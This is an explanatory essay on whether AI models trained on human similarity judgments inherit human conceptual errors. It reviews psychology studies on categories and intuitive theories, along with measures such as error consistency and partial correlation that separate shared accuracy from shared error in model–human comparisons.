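# Whether matching human concepts gives AI human conceptual errors

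## Human concepts and what counts as a conceptual error

A concept lets a person or an AI model treat different things as the same kind, such as robins and penguins as birds. Psychologists have run experiments on human concepts for decades. Machine learning researchers now compare those concepts with the groupings that AI models form, and some train models to group things the way people do. They have good reason to, since human concepts hold a great deal of knowledge about which differences matter. But people also group some things wrongly, in ways that psychologists have measured, and a model that learns from people could learn those mistakes too.

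Suppose developers show thousands of people three pictures at a time, such as a mushroom, a fern and a dog, and ask them to quickly pick the one least like the other two. Researchers call this an odd-one-out task. Each answer is a similarity judgment, a person's report of how alike two or more things are. The developers then adjust a model until its embeddings fit the answers. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an item, and the distance between two embeddings can stand for how unlike the items are. If most people pick the dog, the mushroom's embedding ends up close to the fern's and far from the dog's.

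By lineage, the model's answer is wrong. Fungi share a more recent ancestor with animals than with plants, so the fern is the odd one out. Novick (2009) used this fact in *Hamsters and Parrots and Snakes Oh My* to test what college students infer about living things. The model's answer is still fine for someone stocking a kitchen. Whether the developers have a problem therefore depends on what the model is for, which can't be determined from its answers alone.

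Typicality is how good an example of a category people judge an item to be. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, pointed out that any speaker knows that a chair is a more reasonable example of furniture than a radio. Researchers now use such ratings as benchmarks for models too. A category's boundary separates what the concept includes from what it leaves out, and it is often blurred.

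### Four things that can look like human error

Much of what looks like error in human data is noise. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty college students, in two separate sessions, to judge whether an item belonged to a category for 540 item-category pairs. The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers on clear cases, such as whether chairs or cucumbers are furniture. On moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers between sessions. Changes that follow no pattern are random noise, and averaging over enough answers removes them.

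Disagreement is different because it persists when people are asked again. If half of a group consistently counts bookends as furniture and the other half consistently doesn't, an average of 50 per cent describes nobody in the group. Language can produce such splits. In English, "animal" can mean all animate beings or only non-human ones, while Indonesian has no such double meaning. *Naming Practices and the Acquisition of Key Biological Concepts*, a study of English- and Indonesian-speaking children aged four to nine, traced a difficulty with the word "alive" to this ambiguity and found that the difficulty was greater among the English speakers. Answers collected in English may therefore not represent how people in general decide what is alive.

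Then there are conventions that serve a purpose. A cook's "vegetable" takes in tomatoes and mushrooms and leaves out grass. A botanist who objects has not caught the cook in a mistake, since the cook's category sorts things by how people prepare and eat them, and does it well. Hampton (1998) makes a related point about "fish" and "bird": the concepts that an average person carries around are not the concepts that biologists define under the same names. ("Fish" was also the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's example of an everyday concept that scientists replaced with a more exact one.)

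A conceptual error, in the strict sense, is a systematic way of grouping things that is wrong by a stated external criterion. An external criterion is a standard independent of the human judgments under test, such as a measured distance, a lineage or a later outcome. Without one, saying that people are wrong means little more than that the researcher would have answered differently.

Anyone who calls a human grouping an error should first name the criterion and the purpose that makes it relevant. Novick's students had to infer which of two groups of organisms shares an enzyme with a third. Lineage is the relevant criterion for that purpose, so putting fungi with plants is a conceptual error. Lineage is still a good external criterion when someone is planning a menu, but they don't need it. The criterion and purpose should be named before seeing people's answers because, with enough criteria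 to choose from, someone who has already seen the answers can make almost any human judgment come out right or wrong.

People may hold more than one criterion for a concept at once, so it matters which criterion is named. Philosophers have long discussed Twin Earth, an imaginary planet with a liquid that looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical make-up. Their standard intuition is that the liquid is not water. *Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe, 2017) reports four studies in which ordinary people did not share this intuition. They applied two opposing criteria for membership, one based on superficial features and one on deeper causal properties. Someone who answers by the first criterion when a researcher has the second in mind hasn't made an error in any useful sense.

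### Is a tulip alive?

The best-studied candidates for real conceptual error come from intuitive theories, the explanations of nature that children form before they learn science. Life is a good example because biology gives a criterion for what is alive. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, describe life as a metabolic state, in which an organism uses energy to survive and reproduce. Preschoolers can't see metabolism, so they judge by movement. They count the sun and the clouds as alive, but not trees, typically until they come to think of bodies as systems of organs, by about age ten.

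*Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?* (Goldberg, 2001) tested whether educated adults, who know that trees are alive, retain anything of the earlier concept. In three experiments, each with about thirty undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, students judged as fast as they could whether each word on a screen named a living thing. Goldberg matched the lists for word frequency, length and number of syllables, so that students would not respond more slowly to "tulip" than to "tiger" merely because it is a rarer word. The students were more than 50 milliseconds slower for plants than for animals, and almost 10 per cent less accurate. They also had trouble with nonliving things that move, especially natural ones such as oceans and blizzards, for which accuracy was over 12 per cent lower than for items such as napkins and desks.

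Eight years later, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates and then with biology professors. According to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, the professors worked at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had taught for an average of 25 years. They still had a handicap on plants, though a smaller one than the students had. They did no better than the students on nonliving things such as rivers and trucks.

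No professor of biology believes that plants are dead matter, and a delay of 50 milliseconds is a sign of conflict, not a false belief. *Attention "Blinks" Differently for Plants and Animals* also presents evidence that people's visual attention works differently when they detect a plant than when they detect an animal, so part of the handicap might come from vision rather than concepts. That doesn't easily explain the mistakes of Goldberg's students, who read words and saw no pictures. The false answers also lean in one direction, which distinguishes them from noise.

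### Conflicts between intuition and science

Life might be a special case, so Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) tested ten areas of science in *Ghosts of Theories Past*. They asked 65 undergraduates to mark 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Half of the statements had the same truth value in the intuitive and scientific theories ("The moon revolves around the Earth"), and half had opposite truth values ("The sun revolves around the Earth"). If learning science replaced the intuitive theory, students should find the second group no harder than the first.

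It was harder in all ten areas. Five of them give the range:

| Area | A statement on which intuition and science conflict | Correct where they agree | Correct where they conflict | Extra time for conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology | Coral is alive. | 94% | 71% | 518 ms |
| Matter | Air is composed of matter. | 90% | 61% | 404 ms |
| Astronomy | The sun revolves around the Earth. | 83% | 66% | 243 ms |
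| Mechanics | A moving bullet loses force. | 78% | 50% | 151 ms |
| Evolution | Humans are descended from chimpanzees. | 72% | 47% | 172 ms |

The low scores in mechanics and evolution may not come from a conflict between an old theory and a new one. Many students never properly learn the new theory, as Shtulman and Valcarcel acknowledge, so they answer from the only one they have. The response times are better evidence of conflict. Even when the researchers excluded wrong answers, students were reliably slower on conflicting statements in nine of the ten areas. Familiarity might also explain the delay, since "Coral is alive" is a less familiar thought than "Fish are alive". Shtulman and Valcarcel balanced the statements for length and for the kind of relation they expressed, but that doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

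The evolution figure is perhaps the most worrying in the table for anyone collecting training data. Students averaged 47 per cent correct on true-or-false statements, so on at least one statement, most students chose the wrong answer. Taking the majority's answer, the usual way to correct for unreliable judges, would then add that error to the data. Hurried mistakes about tulips are probably less dangerous, because the extra errors come from a minority.

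Training in science reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, scanned the brains of 25 physicists as they judged similar statements. They judged 96 per cent of the physics statements correctly when the naive idea gave the scientific answer, and 81 per cent when it didn't. They also took 639 milliseconds longer on the second kind. In biology, where the physicists had only basic knowledge, the difference was 273 milliseconds. Frontal regions that neuroscientists associate with inhibiting a ready response were more active when the naive idea conflicted with the scientific answer. The researchers conclude that naive ideas probably persist after a doctorate, and that experts may have to suppress them.

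Explanations by purpose are a more delicate example. Under time pressure, undergraduates accept statements such as "rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink", which they would reject on reflection. Kelemen and colleagues (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested whether physical scientists do the same when they have limited mental resources. Physical scientists explicitly reject such explanations, so testing them is a hard test of the idea that people explain things by purpose by default. According to Allaire-Duquette and colleagues' summary, scientists from top-ranked American universities tended to favour explanations by purpose despite their long education.

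That leaning is a conceptual error in the case of rain, because nothing designed or selected rain to water anybody. In biology, whether it is an error again depends on the criterion. Stern, Delaval and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit associations of teleology and essentialism concepts with genetics concepts*, distinguish two ideas that use the same words. A biologist may properly say that a trait exists for a purpose if natural selection favoured it for serving that purpose. Biologists reject the idea that somebody designed it for that purpose. "Eagles have wings in order to fly" can express either idea, so a researcher who scored every "in order to" as a mistake would count some correct answers as errors.

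Teaching changes people's answers more easily than their first reactions. Young and Shtulman gave 142 children, aged five to twelve, a tutorial of about seven minutes on life or on matter, and the children's accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the subject they had studied rose by 9.4 percentage points. In Young and Shtulman's earlier work with adults, a tutorial helped close the gap in accuracy but did not change the gap in speed. The amount of intuitive error in a set of human judgments therefore depends on who made the judgments, what instruction they had received, and how fast they answered.

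### Similarity that runs one way

Some features of human concepts look like errors to anyone who expects concepts to obey the rules of geometry or logic. In a space of points, the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*. Tversky (1977) showed in *Features of Similarity* that people's similarity judgments often lack this symmetry. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between groups. On average, people rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the reverse.

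Tversky's explanation drops distance altogether. In the contrast model, a person compares two sets of features, *A* for the first item and *B* for the second:

S(a,b) = θ·f(A∩B) − α·f(A−B) − β·f(B−A)

The first term measures the features that the items share. The other two measure the features that only the first item has and those that only the second has, and *f* reflects how salient the features are. When someone asks how similar *a* is to *b*, people focus on *a*, so the features only *a* has weigh more heavily (α is larger than β). In an invented example, North Korea and China share 5 features, North Korea has 2 of its own that come to mind, China has 6, and the weights are θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2. With the same features and weights, the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2.

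By the test above, the country ratings contain no conceptual error, because no external standard fixes how similar North Korea is to China. If the question is how similar the two are *to each other*, the model predicts no asymmetry, and Tversky accepts symmetry as a useful approximation in many contexts. Another of his experiments used a task with right answers, in which 32 people saw two block letters flash up one after the other and said whether they were identical. When one letter contained the other, as E contains F, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time if the standard of comparison was the fuller letter, and 12.4 per cent if it was the simpler one. These errors are systematic, but they are more perceptual than conceptual.

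The model in the opening example represents unlikeness as distance in its embedding. Because distance is symmetric, the embedding cannot represent the direction of a comparison, whatever answers people give. It also represents similarity poorly when different pairs are alike in different ways. In an example Tversky took from William James, Jamaica is like Cuba (geography) and Cuba was like Russia (politics), but Jamaica and Russia were not alike at all. If Cuba's point in the embedding is close to both Jamaica's and Russia's, those two can't easily be far apart.

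### A car seat is a chair, and a chair is furniture

People's judgments about category membership break a rule of logic in much the same way. If every X is a Y and every Y is a Z, then every X is a Z. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for cases where people accept both premises but reject the conclusion. Twenty students rated 80 objects, first as members of narrower groups such as chairs or lamps and then as furniture. All twenty agreed that chairs are furniture, but ten said that a car seat is a chair and not furniture. In a second experiment, with eight categories, 14 of the 15 students who counted clocks as furniture said that Big Ben is a clock but not furniture.

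In the first experiment, 22 per cent of the relevant ratings were intransitive, and in the second, 21 per cent were. Hampton chose the objects to produce this pattern, so these figures don't measure how common it is in ordinary thought. The pattern was stable, however. For most groups of objects, the same items consistently produced it, and in the second experiment the students did not become less sure that clocks are furniture after they had encountered the Big Ben example. By Hampton's analysis, a double meaning of "chair" or "lamp" does not fully explain the pattern, though it may account for up to half of the items he checked.

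Hampton took "a chair is a kind of furniture" to mean that chairs typically are, and most people would say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. On that reading, the students' three answers are consistent, so he did not think them illogical. An error arises only when someone treats the statements as strict rules and chains them. If a developer fills a database with human answers of the form "X is a kind of Y" and lets a program draw the inferences, the program will list Big Ben as furniture because the developer misread people's sensible answers.

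### Are the errors only artefacts of the tasks?

Some cognitive scientists have taken a similar defence much further for physics. In early experiments on intuitive physics, from the late 1970s on, many people seemed to think, as medieval scholars had, that a moving object carries an "impetus" that gradually runs out, whereas under Newton's laws it keeps its speed unless a force acts on it. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews the Bayesian account that became mainstream in the 2010s. On this account, the brain uses roughly correct physical laws to run simulations, much as a video game does. It starts from noisy visual information and saves effort by simulating some objects and ignoring others. Mistakes then come from the noise and the shortcuts, or from puzzles too abstract to simulate.

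If the account is right, people should do well when a task resembles daily life, and they often do. People predict the path of water leaving a curved hose better than that of a ball leaving a curved tube, although the physics is the same. Some people who believe that objects fall at a constant speed still choose accelerating motion as natural when they watch videos of a fall. Models built on Newtonian laws plus noise predict human judgments about block towers, collisions and liquids quite well.

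But making a task realistic does not correct every misjudgment. In one experiment that Vicovaro describes, about half of the participants drew a ball dropped by a moving carrier as falling straight down. The researchers then gave people a more lifelike task, in which they walked with a ball in hand and tried to drop it onto a target on the floor. Again, about half released it directly above the target and missed. Vicovaro concludes that fundamental misconceptions often persist in everyday conditions, and attributes many of them to people applying what they have learned from handling objects to cases where it doesn't hold.

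The defence that the task is unnatural is somewhat persuasive for judgments about what is alive, since nobody outside a laboratory needs to classify a tulip in under a second. It is weaker in the case of the developers in the opening example, who asked for quick answers and so recreated the laboratory's conditions in their training data.

A belief can be a sensible shortcut and still be an error. Belief in impetus serves people well in everyday life because friction slows down things that nobody is pushing. But the belief is false by Newton's laws, and a model that had learned it from people would predict motion incorrectly where there is little friction, such as the path of a satellite.

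## How to tell shared accuracy from shared error

To find out whether a model has people's conceptual errors, researchers first need to measure its representational alignment with people, which is the degree to which the two agree on which things are alike. The usual measurement produces a single score, which can be high because the model and people are right about the same things or because they are wrong about the same things in the same way.

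### The standard comparison

Researchers first choose a set of items and collect human judgments about them, either ratings of how alike two items are or answers to the odd-one-out task. One such set, THINGS, has pictures of 1,854 objects. There are 1.06 billion ways to pick three of them, far too many to ask people about. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023), 1.46 million answers were enough to fit an embedding that predicted people's other choices about as well as the noise in the answers allowed.

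The next step is a similarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every item, where each cell shows how alike two items are. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) uses 4.7 million human answers about the THINGS objects and defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that people keep them together, across all the third objects that could appear with them. If people keep the mushroom and the fern together 80 per cent of the time, their cell contains 0.8.

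The model's matrix comes from its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each item. For each pair of items, researchers compute either the distance between the two lists or their dot product, which they get by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A model can also do the odd-one-out task itself, by pairing the two images with the highest dot product and picking the third. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) scores models by how often they pick the same image as a person, and developers also use people's answers for training.

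Finally, the researchers correlate the two matrices, cell by cell. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends a rank correlation, which measures only how closely the two matrices agree on the order of the pairs, from most to least alike. A difference in scale between the model's distances and people's therefore doesn't lower the model's score.

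People don't fully agree with each other, so no model can agree perfectly with all of them. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement a model can be expected to reach, given how much people agree with each other. Nili and colleagues estimate it as a range. For the upper end, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone's matrices. This estimate is slightly too high because the average includes that person's own noise. For the lower end, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's, which gives an estimate that is slightly too low. If the best model falls short of the range, researchers should look for a better model. If it reaches the range but the range is far below 1, they need better data.

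Statisticians describe the ceiling as the score that the "true" model would get. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) explains that the "true" model is the one that generated the data. Here the data come from people, so the true model matches human judgments, which may be wrong about the world. Averaging does not remove errors that most judges make in the same direction. If most people put mushrooms with ferns, a model that grouped every organism correctly by lineage would score below the ceiling because it did not share their error.

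### Two models with the same score

Suppose people answer 100 odd-one-out questions about living things, where lineage determines the correct answers. The majority is right on 90 questions and wrong on 10. Model A is right on all 100, so it agrees with the majority on 90. Model B repeats all ten of the majority's mistakes and makes ten more on questions the majority gets right, so it also agrees on 90. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether a model shares human errors.

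To separate the two, researchers need the correct answers as well as the human ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which shows whether two systems miss the same items more often than chance would produce. It ignores which answer each system gave and records only whether the answer was right. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Two accurate systems overlap a lot by luck, so the researchers also compute the overlap to expect if the systems made their errors independently. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, this is:

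c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be. Statisticians call this form of correction Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means the systems share no more errors than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. In the example, the majority's accuracy is 0.9 and model B's is 0.8, so the expected overlap is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The observed overlap is 0.90, which gives κ = 0.16 / 0.26 = 0.62. For model A, the expected and observed overlaps are both 0.90, so κ is 0.

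| | Correct by lineage | Same answer as the majority | Human errors repeated | Error consistency with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Model B | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.62 |

Model B's κ is only 0.62, although it repeats every human error. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain that κ can't reach 1 when two systems have different accuracies, because they can't be right and wrong on all the same items. A model much more accurate than people will score low for that reason alone.

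Klein and colleagues prove that when two systems are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it gave the rest independently. Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right. By chance, they would both miss about 4 images. If they both miss 12, they are both right or both wrong on 84 images, compared with 68 expected by chance, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. This is the overlap we would expect if the model had copied half of the person's answers, but κ doesn't show that it did.

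Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that had the shape of one object and the texture of another. Error consistency (κ) averaged 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network at the time. The networks were far more consistent with each other than with people. Klein and colleagues later reanalysed a similar benchmark of 52 networks and found that the gap between people and networks is reliable, but many of the differences between networks are not. With 400 test images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines. They advise using at least 1,000 images, with accuracy around 75 per cent, but claims that one network makes more human-like errors than another often rest on much less data.

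Error consistency also doesn't measure whether two systems give the same wrong answer. If a person calls a blurred dog a cat and a model calls it a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposes a stricter measure, misclassification agreement. It gives the example of an exam, where two students' choices of wrong answer may reveal more about how they reached them. The measure takes only the items that both systems missed and calculates how often they gave the same wrong answer, again corrected for chance. If a person and a model both miss 12 images and choose the same wrong label for 9, when chance would give 3, the score is (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.67. This measure is usually more relevant to conceptual errors because they tend toward particular wrong answers.

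### Errors at matched difficulty

Both measures depend on how hard the items are. On clear pictures, people make almost no errors, so there is little to compare. On pictures so degraded that people can only guess, their errors have no pattern for a model to share. A score averaged over all difficulty levels mixes these cases with the informative ones.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted pictures by how hard people found them. For each level of blur, noise, low contrast and other distortions, they measured how far people's accuracy fell below its level on undistorted pictures, in units of its normal variation on those pictures. They then divided the conditions into four groups, called reference, near, far and extreme. They left the extreme group out when they compared models because people did no better than chance on it.

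They then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same distortion. For example, if two people typically score 0.4 with each other and a model scores 0.2 with people, the model's ratio is 0.5. Dividing this way keeps a model from looking unlike people on pictures where people also differ from each other.

The ranking of the 31 models changed with the difficulty of the pictures. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which relate all parts of the image to each other, on moderately hard pictures, but the transformers were closer to people on very hard ones. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, did well at both levels. Several models came close to the human level on misclassification agreement alone for moderately hard pictures, but no model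 came close overall. Only four people saw each condition, so the differences between families of models are more reliable than the rank of any single model. The models predate the large multimodal systems of 2026, so the method is more useful today than the ranking.

Xu and colleagues suggest that some shared errors occur because a mild distortion can hide the real object and also hint at a particular wrong one, which they call a "false lead". Several people then give the same wrong answer, and some of these false leads also mislead models. In such cases, the shared error may come from the picture. But these models also learned from labels or captions that people wrote, so the experiment can't rule out that they got some of the similarity from people.

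### Removing the truth from a correlation

Many judgments are amounts, such as a distance or a degree of similarity, and sorting them into right and wrong throws away information. For these, researchers can use a partial correlation, which measures how strongly two sets of judgments go together after removing what each has in common with the truth. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two sets, and r₁ₜ and r₂ₜ are their correlations with the truth, then:

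r₁₂|ₜ = (r₁₂ − r₁ₜ r₂ₜ) / √((1 − r₁ₜ²)(1 − r₂ₜ²))

The product r₁ₜ r₂ₜ is the correlation the two sets would have if only the truth linked them. The formula subtracts this product and rescales the remainder.

In *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) used this method to compare people with 64 networks that estimate depth from a single photograph. Participants estimated the distance in metres to eight marked points in each of 654 photographs of indoor scenes. A depth sensor had recorded the real distances, so the researchers could check both the human and network estimates against them. After excluding outliers, they had data from 742 people, with about 19 answers for each point.

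They repeatedly split the people into two random halves and averaged the answers within each half. The averages correlated 0.674 with the true depths and 0.895 with each other. If the truth were the only thing the halves had in common, they would correlate at just 0.674 × 0.674 = 0.454. The partial correlation is therefore:

(0.895 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) = 0.808

So people largely make the same errors about depth. The figure of 0.808 is for group averages, where much of the individual noise cancels out. The partial correlation between single observers was 0.508, which is still high.

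A partial correlation can miss a shared error. If people and a model both judged every distance to be 20 per cent too short, controlling for the true distances would also remove the error, because it is proportional to them. Researchers also need to look at the size and direction of the errors.

The same formula works for concepts, given a third matrix that stands for the truth. For the developers in the opening example, that matrix could record how closely organisms are related. Suppose their model's matrix correlates 0.7 with people's, and each correlates 0.6 with the relatedness matrix. The partial correlation is then (0.7 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.53, so the model and people have a good deal in common that relatedness doesn't explain. This remaining similarity could reflect a shared mistake about fungi or a sensible grouping by use in cooking, because the calculation controls only for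 the criterion that the researchers choose.

### Why accurate networks share some human errors

Kubota and Fukiage divided the human depth errors into parts. People overestimated short distances and underestimated long ones. On the curve fitted to their answers, a point 2 metres away seems about 2.6 metres away, and a point 8 metres away seems about 6.5. People also judged points low in the picture to be closer than points high up. For points at the same real distance, the difference between bottom and top was over four metres. Each photograph also produced its own distortions, as if people had stretched, shifted or tilted the whole scene, and different people tended to distort the same photograph in similar ways.

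The networks shared these errors only in part. The partial correlation with people was about 0.15 to 0.2 for most networks, and the highest was around 0.4. The networks' errors were more like each other's than like people's. Most networks compressed long distances as people do, but less strongly. Their bias towards seeing low points as closer was also much weaker than people's, and some networks trained on street scenes had the opposite bias.

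More accurate networks tended to share more of the distortions that people made in each photograph, which is surprising if one expects better models to make fewer human errors. But the pattern was clear only after the researchers separated the errors into parts. In the raw errors of the networks that estimate depth in metres, accuracy was not clearly related to likeness to people. The researchers also fitted four numbers to only eight points per photograph, so, as they acknowledge, the estimates for any single photograph are rough.

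People and networks were not alike in judging which of two points is closer. People's original answers were wrong for 25 per cent of these pairs. After the researchers corrected for the distortions, the figure fell to 3.5 per cent, lower than for any of the 31 networks they tested on this. The remaining errors were on different pairs for people and networks, and error consistency was near chance even for the most accurate networks. People and networks may therefore stretch and tilt a scene in similar ways but make different mistakes about which points in it are closer.

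The networks did not need to learn from human depth judgments to develop this likeness. Many had trained on measured depths, and others on image sequences or pairs of images from two viewpoints. Kubota and Fukiage think the likeness probably comes from the problem itself. A flat photograph is compatible with many different scenes, so both people and networks have to fall back on what scenes are usually like. Visual cues are weak at long range, so the safer guess there is often a nearer distance, which compresses long distances. Both people and networks also tended to make larger errors on mirrors, windows and ceilings, which offer few reliable cues. The researchers add that the compression could also come from some training methods that penalise errors at long range less, which would make it a result of how engineers built the networks.

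Error transfer occurs when a model acquires a human error because it was trained on human judgments, text or labels. A shared error is not enough to establish transfer, because ambiguous input can lead a model and a person to the same mistake independently. If a vision-language model misjudges a visual illusion as people do, the cause could be the picture itself or something people wrote about it. To establish transfer, researchers have to vary the human data. For example, they can train two copies of a model, identical except that only one learns from human judgments, and check whether the human error is larger in that copy.

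## Where the categories of models and people agree and differ

Models resemble people to some extent even before they are trained on human similarity judgments, so a human-like mistake in a model trained on those judgments may predate that training. Most published comparisons measure only how closely models resemble people, because their items have no right answers, but a few also provide evidence about errors.

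### Boundaries and typicality in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with more than 40 open-weight language models, meaning models whose parameters are public. The human data came from three 1970s studies by Eleanor Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds.

To find a model's category boundaries, the researchers ran k-means on its embeddings of the items. This procedure sorts items into a chosen number of clusters, here the number of human categories, so that each item lies close to its cluster's average position. They then scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about an item's human category from its cluster, after removing the amount expected by chance. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means identical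 groupings. The models averaged about 0.55, which is moderate agreement but doesn't mean that 55 per cent of the items landed in the right category.

The 0.55 is also a best case. A language model produces a new embedding of each word at every layer, and Shani and colleagues used whichever layer of each model agreed best with people. For the input layer, before any processing, they report an average of 0.45, yet the scores they list for individual language models at that layer are all below 0.3. Model size made little difference in English. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

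Agreement on typicality was weak. The researchers measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin", was to the embedding of its category name, "bird", and correlated the resulting ranking with people's typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2. If the method is a fair test, the embeddings in most of these models barely reflect that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is.

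This comparison may not be fair. Word2Vec, a simple program from 2013 that learns from which words occur near each other, reached correlations of 0.35 to 0.44, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.12 to 0.16. Word2Vec is unlikely to contain more knowledge about birds than Llama. These scores come from the input layer, which in a large model is only a look-up table. Most of the models also split an average item into about two pieces, and the researchers averaged the numbers for those pieces. But correlations were also weak at the layer with the best clusters, so the choice of layer may not fully explain the low scores.

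These results are almost entirely about how closely models match people, since only human opinion determines how typical a chair is of furniture. One exception is "bat", which Rosch's 1973 list included as a poor example of a bird. A model that separated bats from birds would agree less with people but be correct about ancestry, though one item hardly changes the total.

### Are human categories inefficient?

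Shani and colleagues also conclude that models organise concepts more efficiently than people do, and that people keep "inefficient" categories because these preserve nuance. They base this on a score, *L*, that adds two costs:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's cluster tells you about which item it is. It is zero when all items are in one cluster, and it rises with more clusters or more equally sized ones. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. The weight β, which the researchers set to 1, determines how much distortion counts. A lower *L* means a better trade-off between complexity and distortion. The models' clusters had a lower *L* than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

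Human categories are lists of words with no distances of their own, so the researchers measured the categories' distortion in each model's embedding. This makes the comparison difficult to interpret, because K-means had already formed the model's clusters to minimize distortion in that same embedding.

Suppose a model places five animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 6, the trout at 7 and the salmon at 8. People group the penguin with the birds, but k-means groups it with the fish because the model placed it closer to them.

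| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: robin, sparrow, penguin / trout, salmon | 0.97 | 4.23 | 5.20 |
| K-means: robin, sparrow / penguin, trout, salmon | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

The human grouping is correct by lineage but scores worse than the model's, and the whole difference comes from the model putting the penguin in the wrong place. For a given number of clusters, no grouping can have less distortion than the best one k-means could find, so the human categories could hardly have scored better on distortion. Complexity isn't a neutral measure of human thought either, because it depends on the sizes of the categories, which depend on how many items the psychologists put on each list.

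The study also found no significant correlation across 13 models between *L* and scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test (r = −0.20), which suggests that a low *L* is not much of an achievement. Shani and colleagues take the lack of correlation as a sign that people's categories serve flexible thinking rather than compression. But it is equally consistent with *L* measuring nothing that matters for performance. A fairer comparison would measure distances in a space that neither people nor models had shaped, such as one based on animals' recorded anatomical traits. Without such a comparison, the claim that human categories are inefficient has little support.

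### Asking models for their judgments

Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the companies do not release the embeddings. But researchers can ask a closed model the same questions they ask people. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 about 4.7 million odd-one-out questions each about the 1,854 THINGS objects. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini received pictures. They fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to each model's answers, to match the number of dimensions that earlier researchers had found in people's answers.

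The answers grouped objects into familiar categories. The researchers assigned each of 1,112 objects to the nearest of 18 category centres. These assignments matched the category labels in the THINGS database 83 per cent of the time with ChatGPT's embedding, 78 per cent with Gemini's and 87 per cent with the human one. Chance was about 10 per cent. Because people wrote the labels, the percentages measure agreement with human categories, not whether those categories are correct.

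Du and colleagues measured similarities in two open models using both the models' answers and their embeddings. For Qwen2-VL, which handles text and pictures, the similarities based on answers correlated 0.70 with human similarities, while those based on embeddings correlated only 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.49. Studies that only read embeddings may therefore underestimate how closely some models' answers match people's. This could also apply to the weak typicality results, but Shani and colleagues did not test it by asking their models for typicality ratings.

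In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open-weight models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Each model answered 35,000 such questions about 128 objects. The researchers fitted an embedding to each model's answers, rotated, shifted and rescaled it to match the human embedding as closely as possible, and calculated how much of the variation in the human embedding it explained.

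Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, predicted likeness to people better than any other feature of the models. Larger models were also more human-like, but size explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for other features. They found no benefit from training on images as well as text. Some open models were more human-like than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, despite scoring much lower on a hard reasoning benchmark. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

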